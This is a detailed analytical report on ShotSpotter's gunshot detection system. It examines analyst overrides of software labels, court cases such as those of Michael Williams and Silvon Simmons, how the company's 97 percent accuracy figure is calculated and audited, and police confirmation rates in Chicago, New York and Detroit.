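This looks like an improvement, because a second opinion is more useful from somebody who hasn't seen the first. The explanation also implies that somebody at the company had a way to tell accurate assessments from inaccurate ones, because otherwise they couldn't know which elements correlate with accurate assessments. AP reports no figure from that work.

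It is less clear how much of the software's assessment is now hidden from analysts. The company spoke of the confidence rating, which is separate from the label, and an analyst who sees "firecracker" without "98 percent" still knows how the software classified the sound. Ginger Ammon, an analyst, told BBC News that she was too busy with the sensor patterns to look at the classification, so it was evidently available to her.

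### Hiring, training and trade secrets

Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter engineer who often testifies for the company, said in a 2013 court hearing that it uses analysts because the system "doesn't have an ear to listen" and so sometimes gave false positives. He said classification was the hardest part of the process because the company can't control where people fire guns. According to AP's account of the hearing, the company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers because they know firearms, and musicians because they "tend to have a more developed ear". Trainees listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visit rifle ranges.

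Training at a rifle range is useful because every bang is known to be a shot, but it doesn't teach the harder skill of telling a pistol in an alley from a firecracker in the same alley. To learn that, trainees need many recordings of things other than guns, and someone to tell them when they are wrong. The training may include this, but Greene's description, as reported by AP, mentions only gunfire and doesn't mention a final examination. Hiring former police officers could both help and hurt accuracy. They know what guns sound like, but they may also regard a missed shooting as much worse than an unnecessary police trip, which would lower their threshold for classifying a sound as gunfire.

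The Cook County Public Defender's Office, which represents poor defendants in Chicago, says it sent ShotSpotter several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals or scientific protocols and received only the 19 pages. ShotSpotter acknowledged to AP that it has other "comprehensive training and operational materials" but called them confidential and a trade secret. In a court filing, the company stated that "no official or formal training materials exist" for its forensic experts, who write reports for court rather than review live alerts, and that they learn on the job from scientists and experienced colleagues.

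Defence lawyers argue, according to the Associated Press, that secrecy deprives the accused of the right to confront the evidence against them. A company can have good reasons to protect its software and even its training course from competitors, but those reasons don't apply to its analysts' error rates. Knowing how often ShotSpotter's analysts mistake firecrackers for gunfire, for example, would not help a competitor build a similar system.

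### The Michael Williams case

The document became public because of the murder prosecution in which an analyst overruled a firecracker label. Burke, Mendoza and colleagues reconstructed the case in *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, an AP investigation from August 2021. On a Sunday night in May 2020, during the unrest after George Floyd's killing, Michael Williams gave a lift to Safarian Herring, a young man he had seen around his Chicago neighbourhood. Williams told police that another car pulled up beside his at an intersection and a man in its passenger seat fired a shot that hit Herring. Williams drove him to hospital, where Herring died.

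ShotSpotter's sensors picked up a loud noise, which the software classified as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence. An analyst quickly overrode the software, and the police received an alert with the address 5700 South Lake Shore Drive. Three months later they arrested Williams for murder. They had no eyewitness and no gun from the scene, and they gave no motive in their report. Prosecutors relied on ShotSpotter and a silent video of Williams's car driving through the intersection.

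Another employee, Walter Collier, later prepared a forensic report for the prosecution. Collier had spent more than two decades in the Chicago police before he joined the company. His report gave an address on the street where Williams had been driving, about a mile from the address in the alert. The full alert, which ShotSpotter later gave to AP, put the sound at about the same coordinates as Collier's report, at the edge of a large park whose official address is a mile away. This suggests an innocent reason for the change of address, but journalists had reported that the company appeared to have moved the shot to fit the charge. AP added a correction.

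The prosecution's theory that Williams shot Herring inside the car was a larger problem, because ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago covers only gunfire fully outdoors and explicitly excludes shots in vehicles. ShotSpotter says in its complaint against VICE that it reminded the prosecutors of this and that they then dropped the case. It declined to tell AP when it had contacted them. Williams's lawyer, Brendan Max, said the charges were dropped two months after he subpoenaed the company's correspondence with the prosecutors. In July 2021, the prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case for insufficient evidence, and he did. Williams had been in jail for about 11 months.

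The analyst's override was probably right, but the company's lawyers go too far when they call it "unquestionably correct" in the complaint. They argue that a gunshot, not a firework, killed Herring. The argument has force because, on Williams's own account, somebody fired a gun near that intersection that night. If the sensors recorded that shot, the analyst was right and the software was badly wrong. But Herring's death proves only that there was a gunshot, not that this recording contains it, and by the company's own terms the system may not pick up a shot fired in or from a car.

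### Alerts, forensic reports and the charge of altering evidence

The Williams case involved two judgments, which press coverage sometimes confused. An analyst makes the first in under a minute, from short audio clips, so that police can reach the scene quickly. A forensic engineer makes the second weeks or months later. ShotSpotter says its forensic staff spend an average of eight hours on each incident, search longer recordings from more sensors, and work out the time and place of individual shots. If a gunman fires while moving, the alert shows one dot near the middle of his path, whereas the forensic report can show where he fired each shot.

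VICE reported in July 2021 that ShotSpotter's analysts often modified alerts at the request of police. The company categorically denied this, saying that it never alters the original incident report, that it stores the conclusion of each layer of review so that others can audit the process, and that every audio file carries a 32-character code that would change if anybody edited the file. It added that no court had ever found that it altered or fabricated evidence. It also told VICE that the results of its forensic reports are "100% accurate", a level of accuracy that no human process achieves.

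Most of this reply concerns tampering. A file code can show that nobody added a bang to a recording, but not that the reviewer judged the sound independently. If an employee changes "helicopter" to "gunshots" after hearing from the police, the audio is unaltered and the stored history correctly records the change. Such influence matters more than forgery for the accuracy of human review, and there is sworn testimony about it.

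### Silvon Simmons in Rochester

On the evening of April 1, 2016, police officer Joseph Ferrigno chased Silvon Simmons down a driveway in Rochester, New York, and shot him three times. Ferrigno said Simmons had fired first. Simmons said he had no gun. Nobody disputes that Ferrigno fired four times, so the question was whether another shot came before those four.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), set out how the classification changed:

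| When | What happened to the classification |
|---|---|
| About 9:09 pm, April 1 | The software counts three sounds, labels them "Helicopter" and sends no alert |
| Later that night | A police officer asks ShotSpotter to check a longer stretch of audio for additional shots |
| Shortly before 1 am, April 2 | An employee changes the label to "Multiple Gunshots", with the note "per customer", and the count to four |
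| April 8 | Greene's forensic report gives five shots, the first about two seconds before the rest |

The software had mislabeled a police shooting as a helicopter. The system was in a setting called "squelch mode" and acknowledged the incident automatically, so apparently no analyst heard the sounds when they happened. The new label was right to the extent that at least four of the sounds were gunshots.

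In the case of the fifth sound, the officer who contacted ShotSpotter didn't say how many shots he thought there had been, according to the court, but by asking for additional ones he told the company what he hoped to find. A second officer, Robert Wetzel, testified at trial that he opened a chat session with ShotSpotter and supplied the location, the time, the possible number of shots and the calibre of the weapons, according to Techdirt's *Man Shot By Cops Claims Shotspotter Found Phantom 'Gunshot'*. The prosecution used the employees' opinion on the fifth sound to support the police account, but because the employees had been given such direct contextual information, their opinion was not independent of that account. This doesn't mean that they misheard.

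At Simmons's criminal trial, the prosecutor asked Greene whether such reclassifications were a regular part of the business. Burke and colleagues report that he answered, "Yes, it is. It happens all the time," and added that the company trusts its police customers to be "really upfront and honest with us". (They date the testimony to 2016, but according to the court record the trial was in October 2017.) In a San Francisco murder trial, Greene gave similar testimony about an analyst who had moved an alert by a block, to the scene of the crime.

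The Rochester jury acquitted Simmons of trying to kill the officer but convicted him of possessing a weapon. In February 2018 the trial judge threw out the conviction, concluding that he should have excluded the recording and Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots. The prosecutors said that without the ShotSpotter evidence they could not prove Simmons had a loaded gun, and the judge dismissed the case.

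Simmons then sued the city, the officers and ShotSpotter. In 2023 the federal court ended his claims against the company before trial. The court found no evidence that anyone had fabricated the fifth shot and described the contacts with police as cooperation with an investigation. It didn't have to decide whether the fifth sound was a gunshot.

### What courts have ruled

At the 2024 jury trial of Simmons's claims against the officers, the judge let jurors hear the ShotSpotter recording and let Greene explain how the system had made it, but barred ShotSpotter employees from giving an opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. The jury found for the officers. In June 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), an order that sets no precedent. Simmons had complained that the recording could mean different things to different people,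 and the judges replied that this was why a jury should hear it.

The court excluded the opinion of a man who had analysed such recordings for years, and left untrained jurors to classify the sounds themselves. That result is rather strange, but it follows from the rules, because an expert's opinion has to meet tests that a recording doesn't. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, the company's chief executive, Clark, and its head of litigation support, Dooher, called the order a "sharp, unambiguous ruling". The order clearly supported admitting the recordings, but it did not endorse the staff's classifications, which the jury was not supposed to receive as expert opinion. The appeals judges did not discuss how often analysts are wrong.

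Other courts have admitted more of this evidence. ShotSpotter lists fifteen cases in which its evidence survived a Frye or Daubert hearing, the two main American tests for scientific evidence. Under Frye, the judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. Under Daubert, the judge examines the method's reliability more directly and usually considers its known or potential error rate. Seven of the fifteen cases come from California, which uses a version of the Frye test. A method can pass that test without anyone stating an error rate for the human reviewers, though opposing lawyers had good reason to ask for one and some probably did.

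Judges have also changed their minds or disagreed about admitting ShotSpotter evidence. In 2014 a California judge excluded it from a gang murder trial because the method had not reached general acceptance, but three years later he ruled it admissible. In *United States v. Godinez*, which concerned the shooting of a federal agent in Chicago, an appeals court ruled in 2021 that the trial judge should have vetted the reliability of the data before the jury heard it, but upheld the conviction on the other evidence. ShotSpotter fairly points out that the court criticized the judge's procedure, not the company's technology, but proper vetting would have been an obvious occasion to ask about error rates.

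Defendants have sometimes had trouble obtaining the underlying material. In *People v Gutierrez*, a Bronx decision, Collins (2023) writes that the court told prosecutors to find out what records existed about a ShotSpotter activation and give them to the defence, but the prosecutors failed to do so.

In Pennsylvania the argument has been about whether a defendant may question the analyst at all. Prosecutors accused Angelo Weeden of firing at a car in Pittsburgh in 2018 and showed the jury an "Investigative Lead Summary", a printout of the alert data that identified two sounds as gunshots. A detective who had not prepared the summary presented it in court. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that this was lawful because the summary's main purpose was to help police respond to an emergency. That made it similar to a recorded emergency call, and the constitutional right to confront witnesses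 doesn't cover such statements.

The judges disagreed about whether a person had contributed to the printout. The legal blog post *Confrontation Clause; Testimonial Statements* quotes a passage from the case describing a computer-generated document that "was not amended by any individual". Justice Wecht (2023), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, accepted the result as binding law but rejected that description. He pointed out that an analyst had listened to the sounds and identified them as gunshots, and that the printout gave the analyst's email address. It also carried the company's warning that it should be used only for initial investigation, because a forensic engineer might later change the time, place or number of shots.

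Wecht was right about the facts, and his point matters in court. If a court treats the classification as a computer's output, the defence has nobody to cross-examine. The analyst also need not appear if the court treats them as a witness to an emergency. Either way, the defence can't ask how long the analyst listened, what label the machine gave, or how often that analyst is wrong.

In May 2026, the same court ruled on another ShotSpotter case, in which Pittsburgh police had stopped and detained Jamar Foster on the street near the site of an alert. *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (Hall, 2026) reports that a sharply divided court found that the alert and the officers' own observations together justified the stop, though neither would have been enough alone. The ruling concerned reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than proof at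 trial, and didn't settle whether a jury may hear an analyst's classification. Under the ruling, a published alert gives police a reason to look around but isn't enough by itself to justify detaining the nearest person.

### Which decisions reach a court

The court cases make the analysts look more accurate than a representative sample would. Herring was shot dead in Chicago. In Rochester, a police officer fired four times. Weeden's alleged victim had two bullet holes in her car, and in another of the company's fifteen cases the defendant admitted firing at a passing car but claimed self-defence. A listener who classed every sound as gunfire would have been right in all four about whether a gun had gone off. False alarms seldom reach court because prosecutors have no use for an alert about a firecracker. Wrongly dismissed gunshots can come to light when somebody is hurt and the police ask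 the company to look again, as they did in Rochester, but most dismissed events will never be reviewed again.

The cases are also few. By January 2023, the company's experts had testified in 250 of them, a tiny number compared with the alerts it publishes in a single year. An error rate can't be calculated from such a small and skewed selection.

ShotSpotter's own files would be more informative. If the company keeps the conclusion from every layer of review, as it says it does, it can count how often a forensic engineer with eight hours disagreed with an analyst who had less than one minute. That count still wouldn't measure the analysts' accuracy against known truth, because the engineers work for the same company, usually know that police are investigating a shooting, and presumably see few of the sounds that analysts dismissed.

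## Accuracy figures calculated from customers' error reports

SoundThinking usually defends the reliability of its alerts by citing an accuracy of 97 percent. The company calculates this figure by investigating police departments' reports of false alerts and of shootings that produced no alert. It counts every alert that nobody reports as false as correct. Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, has audited the figure, and SoundThinking commissioned the audits.

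### How the company calculates the figure

The 2022 and 2023 audits list the kinds of error but print no formula. There is one in SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to an American campaign group that wants cities to drop the system. It defines the accuracy that the company guarantees in its contracts. If $N$ is the number of published alerts, $FP$ the number of false alerts and $FN$ the number of gunshots for which the system wrongly sent no alert, then

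$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FP + FN}{N + FN}.$$

This ratio differs from accuracy in the usual sense because it leaves out the firecrackers that analysts correctly dismissed. Weather forecasters use it for storm warnings and call it the critical success index. It is a sensible measure as long as somebody counts all the errors.

According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), ShotSpotter responds to a complaint by opening a ticket, reviewing the incident and reaching one of five findings. The first two columns below come from the audit, and the third follows from how the system works.

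| Company's finding | What happened | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | There was no gunfire, but police got an alert | Analyst, after the software let the sound through |
| False negative | The system detected gunfire but published no gunfire alert | Software or analyst |
| Missed | The system did not detect the gunfire | Sensors or software, before any analyst listened |
| Mislocated | The alert was more than 25 metres off | Mostly the location software |
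| No error | The complaint was wrong, or the system does not claim to detect such gunfire | None |

The last row covers shots indoors, shots outside the coverage area and shots from small-calibre weapons. Both audits define a small calibre as less than 25 millimetres, presumably an error for 0.25 inches, since a 25-millimetre threshold would exclude ordinary pistols and rifles.

It is unclear whether missed and mislocated shots lower the 97 percent figure. They apparently don't lower Detroit's. A two-page scorecard, which the city released to the news site BridgeDetroit after a year's wait, covers 7,188 alerts from 2021 and the first half of 2022. It lists 17 false positives, 18 false negatives, 9 shootings that the sensors missed altogether and 6 mislocated ones, and gives an accuracy of 99.6 percent for 2021 and 99.5 percent for the first half of 2022. The formula gives 99.3 percent for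 the whole period if all 50 errors count, and 99.5 percent, which is closer to the scorecard's figures, if only the false positives and false negatives do. The national audits may count more broadly, since Edgeworth refers to gunfire that the system correctly "detected, classified, and published".

In Detroit, the company also leaves out the 48 hours around New Year's Eve and the Fourth of July because of the fireworks. That is a reasonable contract term, but those nights have the lowest base rate and probably the most confusing sounds, so they would be the best test of the analysts.

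Edgeworth Economics reports an accuracy for all customers combined of 97.42 percent in 2019, 97.70 in 2020, 97.82 in 2021 and 97.63 in 2022. A web search found no audit of any later year. SoundThinking still relied on the 2019 to 2022 audits in a 2024 response to a critical letter to the Department of Homeland Security, and it was still advertising 97 percent accuracy on its product page in April 2026.

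The audits also give the share of alerts that customers reported as false, which was 0.36 percent in 2022, or about 970 alerts. The company calls this its false positive rate, but it is a share of published alerts, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If the auditors used the contract formula, the other errors in 2022 come to about 5,600, nearly six for every alert reported as false.

That ratio looks odd, because most public criticism of ShotSpotter concerns false alerts. It probably has more to do with which errors police can notice than with any tendency of the analysts to dismiss too many sounds. Officers who find a wounded man on a street where there was no alert know that something went wrong, but if they answer an alert and find an empty street, they can't tell whether somebody fired a gun there.

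### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose that the company publishes 1,000 alerts in a city and the police report 30 of them as false. The accuracy is 97 percent. If the police noticed and reported only one false alert in five, there were really 150, and the true figure is 85 percent. (Had the errors been missed shots instead, they would also have enlarged the denominator, and the true figure would be 87 percent.) In general, if customers report a share $r$ of all false alerts,

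$$\text{true accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{reported accuracy}}{r}.$$

| Share of errors that customers report | True accuracy when the reported figure is 97% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 10% | 70% |

Nobody has measured $r$. It could be high in a department that follows up every alert and close to zero in one that doesn't follow them up.

SoundThinking's own arguments suggest that $r$ is low for false alerts. In June 2024 New York City's comptroller criticised the system because police had confirmed only 8 to 13 percent of alerts as shootings in the first half of 2023. SoundThinking (2024) replied that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence", pointing out correctly that revolvers keep their casings, some gunmen pick theirs up, and witnesses often refuse to talk. But if an empty street doesn't show that an alert was false,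 officers who find one have no grounds for reporting a false alert. The company's figure then counts the alert as correct, whereas the comptroller's method counts all unresolved alerts against the system.

The company attached five New York recordings to its letter. Police had found nothing to confirm them, but the company said that even an untrained listener could easily recognise gunshots. That may be true, but the recordings can't prove it, because a test of the analysts would have to establish whether people can recognise gunshots by listening.

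SoundThinking also argues that police have a financial reason to report errors, since fees go down if accuracy falls below 90 percent. The incentive is weak for most customers. A city with 1,000 alerts and 30 known false ones would have to find more than 70 others to save any money, and the savings would go to the city, not to the officer who fills in the form. A department that relies on the alerts may still report errors to get better alerts, but one that has told its city council the system works may be less willing to report them.

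Complaints are a good way to find a broken sensor or a sudden change in quality. They also reveal some shootings that no alert reported, but the share is unknown, and an independent list of shootings can produce a very different accuracy figure. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024), a study of a one-year pilot in North Carolina, found 52 known incidents in which gunfire wounded or killed somebody. ShotSpotter had published alerts for 26 of them. The evaluators attributed eight of the misses to system failure or human error. If the other 18 were outside what the system is claimed to detect, it caught 26 of 34, or 76 percent. Eight misses would barely change an accuracy figure calculated by dividing errors by all of a year's alerts. The evaluators said that there were probably false positives too, but that they had no way to estimate how many.

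### Do customers who report more errors show lower accuracy?

Edgeworth Analytics knew that some clients report much less than others, and tested whether this inflated the overall accuracy figure. It first removed the clients whose reporting intensity was at or below the 5th percentile, and then those at or below the 10th. It also kept these clients in but raised their reporting to the level of the 5th or 10th percentile client, assuming that every additional report correctly identified a false alert. In each case overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The firm concluded that the figure does not appear to be sensitive to differences in reporting.

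"Less than one percent" is a much larger share of an error rate of two or three percent than of a 97 percent accuracy rate. The next table converts the auditors' accuracy figures into error rates and excludes new clients, pilot programmes and others from whom the company expected no feedback.

| Year | All these clients | Without the lowest-reporting 5% | Without the lowest-reporting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
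| 2019 | 2.61% | 2.97% | 3.35% |
| 2020 | 2.34% | 2.74% | 3.04% |
| 2021 | 2.21% | 2.59% | 2.74% |

Dropping a tenth of the clients raises the error rate by 24 to 30 percent. Even if those clients had reported no errors, they must have received about a fifth of all alerts to raise the rate that much, so some of them were large cities. Campaign Zero claims that Chicago reported no false positives over six months in 2021. SoundThinking labelled the group's wider criticism of the audit "Not true" but gave no figure for Chicago in its answer.

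Some of the rise in the table is automatic. The check removes any client with few complaints, which raises the average error rate whether that client's police are careless about reporting errors or its alerts are unusually good, so it can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of client.

A bigger difficulty is that the check only compares customers with one another. If every police department noticed only one false alert in five, they would all have similar reporting rates, and removing the tenth that report least would barely change the accuracy figure, which would still be far too high. Raising the lowest reporters to the 10th percentile has the same weakness, because the customer at the 10th percentile is also a low reporter. The accuracy for the tenth of customers that report most would have been more informative, along with some evidence of how carefully they follow up their alerts.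 The checks make it unlikely that a few departments that rarely report errors explain the 97 percent, but they don't rule out the possibility that most errors go unnoticed everywhere.

The auditors also took the company's verdicts on individual complaints as they found them. They compared the monthly scorecards that clients receive with the underlying data and recalculated the percentages. When Edgeworth Analytics announced its first audit in 2021, it described the company's claims as "consistent with data based on actual customer feedback". That is a fair description of what such an audit can establish. (The 2023 report also has a slip. It gives 276,132 alerts for 2022 after leaving out some accounts, which is more than the 270,367 it gives for all accounts.)

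### New York's figures

New York requires the company to reach 90 percent accuracy in each borough separately, whereas other customers assess their whole coverage area at once. The letter to the comptroller includes the monthly results from January 2022 to June 2024, based on what the police reported. They range from 78 percent (Manhattan, February 2022) to 100 percent (Staten Island, three times). Of the 150 monthly figures, 23 are below 90 percent, and 12 of those are for Manhattan.

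SoundThinking says this performance is consistent with the national audit, but the simple average of New York's monthly figures for 2022 is about 92 percent, against 97.63 percent nationally. New York's reported error rate was therefore more than three times the national one. Weighting the boroughs by their number of alerts would change the average somewhat, but even the two best boroughs, Brooklyn and Queens, averaged only about 94 percent that year.

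New York may have more real errors, especially among Manhattan's tall buildings. Its police may also report more of the errors they find. The published figures can't separate these explanations. If New York's police do report more, the 97 percent figure is partly a result of other customers not reporting errors. The company's letter also cites Richland County, South Carolina, where local figures put false positives at around 3 percent. SoundThinking presents this as good news, and it may well be, but it is eight times the national rate in the audits.

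The company paid only $90,756 in penalties for poor months in New York over the period, about half a percent of its subscription fees since the new terms began. It paid a penalty each time a borough missed the target in two of the three months of a quarter, and at no other time. In July 2022, four of the five boroughs were below 90 percent, but the company paid a penalty only for Manhattan, which missed the target again in September.

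### Why this is not the analysts' accuracy

The same review centers handle sounds from New York and Detroit, but in 2022 the reported error rate was about 8 percent in New York and half a percent in Detroit. Most of the difference must come from the streets, the sensors, the mix of sounds and the police who report the errors, rather than from the analysts' accuracy.

Even if customers reported every error, the figure would not show how accurate the analysts are, because it covers the whole system. The audits do not show whether the analyst or the software caused each false negative. They also do not count correctly dismissed events, and that count is needed to calculate the analysts' false-alarm rate.

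A bad analyst can even raise the accuracy figure. In the invented example from the start, the software forwarded 450 of 500 gunshots and 600 other sounds. The careful analyst publishes 405 of the gunshots and 60 of the other sounds. A colleague publishes all 1,050 without listening. Suppose police report one in five missed shootings, because there is sometimes a victim, but only one in 50 false alerts.

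| | Careful analyst | Analyst who publishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Published alerts | 465 | 1,050 |
| Precision | 87% | 43% |
| Formula with all errors known | 72% | 41% |
| Formula with reported errors only | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The colleague sends the police ten times as many false alerts but gets the better score, because nearly all of those alerts go unreported and they also increase the denominator. The score ranks the two correctly only if police report at least about one false alert in fifteen. A company that judged its staff by this figure could therefore reward them for publishing doubtful sounds, and nobody would see it in the figure. This doesn't mean that ShotSpotter's analysts behave like the colleague.

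### The guarantee and the marketing department

The best-known criticism of the company's figures comes from one of its own witnesses, the engineer Paul Greene. The sensors' accuracy came into question at the San Francisco trial of Michael Reed, whom prosecutors accused of shooting at a car full of people (Lamb, 2017, *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy*). Greene testified that the guarantee "was put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", according to ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*. Hansen and Bořil also quote him as saying, "We need to give them [customers] a number."

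Four years later, after VICE had repeated the testimony, ShotSpotter (2021) accused VICE of twisting Greene's words. The company said that the 97 percent figure comes directly from police reports, and that it promises 90 percent because customers expect and deserve a minimum.

The company is right that the guarantee and the 97 percent figure are different numbers. Greene was talking about a contractual promise, and he testified before the first year that the 97 percent covers, so his testimony can't show that the marketing department invented that figure. There is also nothing wrong with a sales department writing a guarantee. But the promise was weak. According to Hansen and Bořil, the company said in 2017 and earlier that it would detect at least 80 percent of detectable outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 metres. A system that reported every bang in the city as gunfire could have met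 that, because false alerts didn't count against it. The present guarantee is better because it counts false alerts, but it includes only those that customers report.

### Has anybody tested the analysts?

SoundThinking says it tests its reviewers. Each analyst must complete a two-month certification course that requires them to detect gunfire with 99 percent accuracy, and the company then monitors their performance and retrains them when necessary. In 2021 ShotSpotter wrote that it rigorously trains and tests every reviewer to meet its "quality objectives", and its page answering critics says it constantly monitors the entire process for quality. None of these documents gives any results from the testing or monitoring.

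The 99 percent is a pass mark, and its usefulness as a measure of accuracy depends on the test. If "detect gunfire" means only recognising real gunshots, a trainee who answers "gunfire" every time will score 100 percent. If it means classifying both gunshots and other sounds correctly 99 percent of the time, it implies a $d'$ of about 4.7, much higher than the 2 or 2.9 of the hypothetical analysts described earlier. A trainee could reach that on clear recordings and still struggle to classify a single distant bang on a rainy night.

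The number of test recordings also matters. A trainee who gets 99 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy between about 95 and nearly 100 percent. A tester would need 299 correct answers out of 299 to show with 95 percent confidence that a trainee is at least 99 percent accurate. Testing also requires knowing the right answers. If the answer key for street recordings consists of earlier analysts' decisions, the test measures how well trainees agree with those analysts.

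Even without knowing what made the sounds, the company could give the same recordings to two analysts, or to the same analyst a few months apart, and count how often the answers differ. Frequent disagreement would show that the decision depends on who is on duty, although agreement wouldn't prove that either analyst was right. SoundThinking may well do this, but in its replies to critics it doesn't mention such checks or give figures for agreement between analysts.

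Campaign Zero had alleged that ShotSpotter has never published results from validation testing. SoundThinking answered "Not true" and cited the 97 percent accuracy figure that Edgeworth audited and a 99 percent customer retention rate, neither of which came from a test. This reply would have been the obvious place to mention a published test. *Bang, Boom, Pop*, a campaign website, quotes Clark, the chief executive, acknowledging to the BBC that there has been no academic peer review of the service, but adding that more than 100 customers had analysed it over twenty years by using it every day.

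According to the ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, the company turned down a request for an independent test from IPVM, a research publication on security technology. There is also no standard test that the company could take. Hansen and Bořil write that speaker recognition researchers share recordings and compare systems by agreed measures, whereas gunshot detection companies run their own experiments and decide which results to publish.

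A brief web search found no published test in which ShotSpotter's analysts classified sounds of known origin. But trial transcripts or company filings could contain qualification scores that such a search would miss, and the company presumably has the scores from its certification course on file. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), an article in a Stanford law journal, says that innocent noises routinely cause false alerts. The 97 percent figure can't refute that, but unconfirmed alerts can't show how often it happens either, because the true sources of the sounds are unknown.

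Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, propose using IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that already applies to medical devices and aircraft software. It requires the most rigorous checks where a mistake could kill someone, and they argue that sending armed officers to a street qualifies. To count as independent, testers must use their own tools and staff, choose for themselves what to examine, and have a budget that the developer doesn't control. An audit that the company pays for, and that accepts the company's verdict on each complaint, does not meet these conditions. The standard was written for software, but its final stage, acceptance testing, examines a system in its real setting with its usual operators, which for ShotSpotter would have to include the analysts.

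## What police found where alerts sent them

Officers sent to a street by a published alert look for casings, victims and witnesses, then report what they found. Auditors, researchers and defence lawyers have compared alerts with these reports in several American cities. In most of those cities, officers found evidence of a shooting after fewer than one in five alerts. SoundThinking assumes the other alerts were correct unless the police complain, and some of its critics assume they were false, but nobody knows what made most of these sounds.

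### Two studies of the same Chicago records

The dispute began in May 2021, when civil rights lawyers published an analysis of Chicago's dispatch records from July 1, 2019 to April 14, 2021. According to the MacArthur Justice Center's *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* (2022), 89 percent of ShotSpotter deployments led police to no gun-related crime, and 86 percent to no crime at all. The study became known for the number 40,000, which is the number of deployments after which officers reported no crime of any kind, not the total number of alerts. If 40,000 is 86 percent, officers responded to about 47,000 alerts. In *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong*, SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, mistakenly matches the 40,000 with the 89 percent of deployments that led to no gun-related crime.

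Three months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered an overlapping period, examining 50,176 alerts that the city dispatched between January 2020 and May 2021. The office counted an alert as a find if it led to a case report whose main charge probably involved a gun, such as homicide, reckless discharge or unlawful possession. It counted 4,556 finds, or 9.1 percent of all dispatches. However, 8,346 dispatches had no recorded outcome, and among the other 41,830 the share was 10.9 percent.

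EFF (2021) confused the two shares, applying the 9 percent for all alerts to only those with a recorded outcome. The mistake is understandable, since the office's own summary gives the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome and the 9.1 percent in the same sentence. The higher share may well be the fairer one. The office kept 8,379 events that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, almost exactly the number of alerts without an outcome. If these are mostly the same records, the lower share counts some shootings once as a find and at least once more as a failure.

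The definition of a find is both too broad and too narrow. A loaded pistol under the seat of a passing car counted, although it doesn't prove that the sound was a gunshot. The 766 alerts that ended in a report of damage to a vehicle or other property didn't count, although some of that damage may have been bullet holes. By far the most common outcome was the code "Other Police Service", used for 29,480 alerts, and that code doesn't distinguish an empty street from one littered with burnt firecrackers.

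The two studies agree closely, but they draw on the same dispatch data and overlap by more than 15 months, so the second is a check on the first one's counting and adds little independent evidence. Edgeworth Economics (2022), the firm that audits the company's accuracy figure, objected that the lawyers had picked a period with protests, a pandemic and unprecedented gun violence. Those conditions could have affected the results, but the share of dispatches where officers found no evidence of gun crime hardly changed afterwards. It was 90.4 percent in the year from April 15, 2021, according to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings*.

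SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the Inspector General had audited how police used the tool, not how well it works, and had "incomplete and irreconcilable data". Both points are fair. Deputy inspector general Deborah Witzburg said the report was "not about technological accuracy", and her office wrote that poor police records hindered a proper evaluation.

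### New York's three categories

New York's records are more useful because they separate alerts that police couldn't confirm from alerts that they attributed to something else. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives this breakdown for June 2023:

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
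| Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Police confirm a shooting if they recover a gun, ballistic evidence or video, if there is a victim or an eyewitness, if they make an arrest on the spot, or if somebody calls 911 to report a shooting. The auditors found that police confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July 2022, 17 percent in September 2022, and between 8 and 13 percent in each month from January to June 2023.

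The police department rejected this as a measure of performance. It said that the count includes only what officers learn at the scene, and that later evidence can confirm an alert they couldn't. That must happen sometimes, but the department doesn't record when it does, so it couldn't say how much higher the true share would be.

A much longer series became public that December. Brooklyn Defender Services (2024), which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, obtained the police log of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57 percent of them. The log marks each alert "TRUE" or "FALSE", and "FALSE" means only that police did not confirm it. The defenders explain this in their report, but its summary refers to "largely false alerts".

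The comptroller, Brad Lander, made the same jump. In New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he said that "false positives" send police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time. That is the 818 alerts out of 940 that were not confirmed shootings. His own auditors had listed only 47 of them as unfounded. (He returned the contract over procedural flaws, not because of the audit, and the police later renewed it for three years.)

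### Detroit's guns and arrests

In Detroit, Dawson Kinsman and five colleagues used a public records request to obtain the outcomes of alerts from ShotSpotter's first deployment in the city. The study was still under peer review when two of the researchers, Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee, described it to The Conversation (2026). Of 5,853 alerts, 2 led to at least one arrest, and 798, or 13.6 percent, led police to recover at least one firearm. The system went live in 2021, and the data end in November 2022. Some reprints wrongly date the alerts from February 2018, which is when the researchers' data on emergency calls begin.

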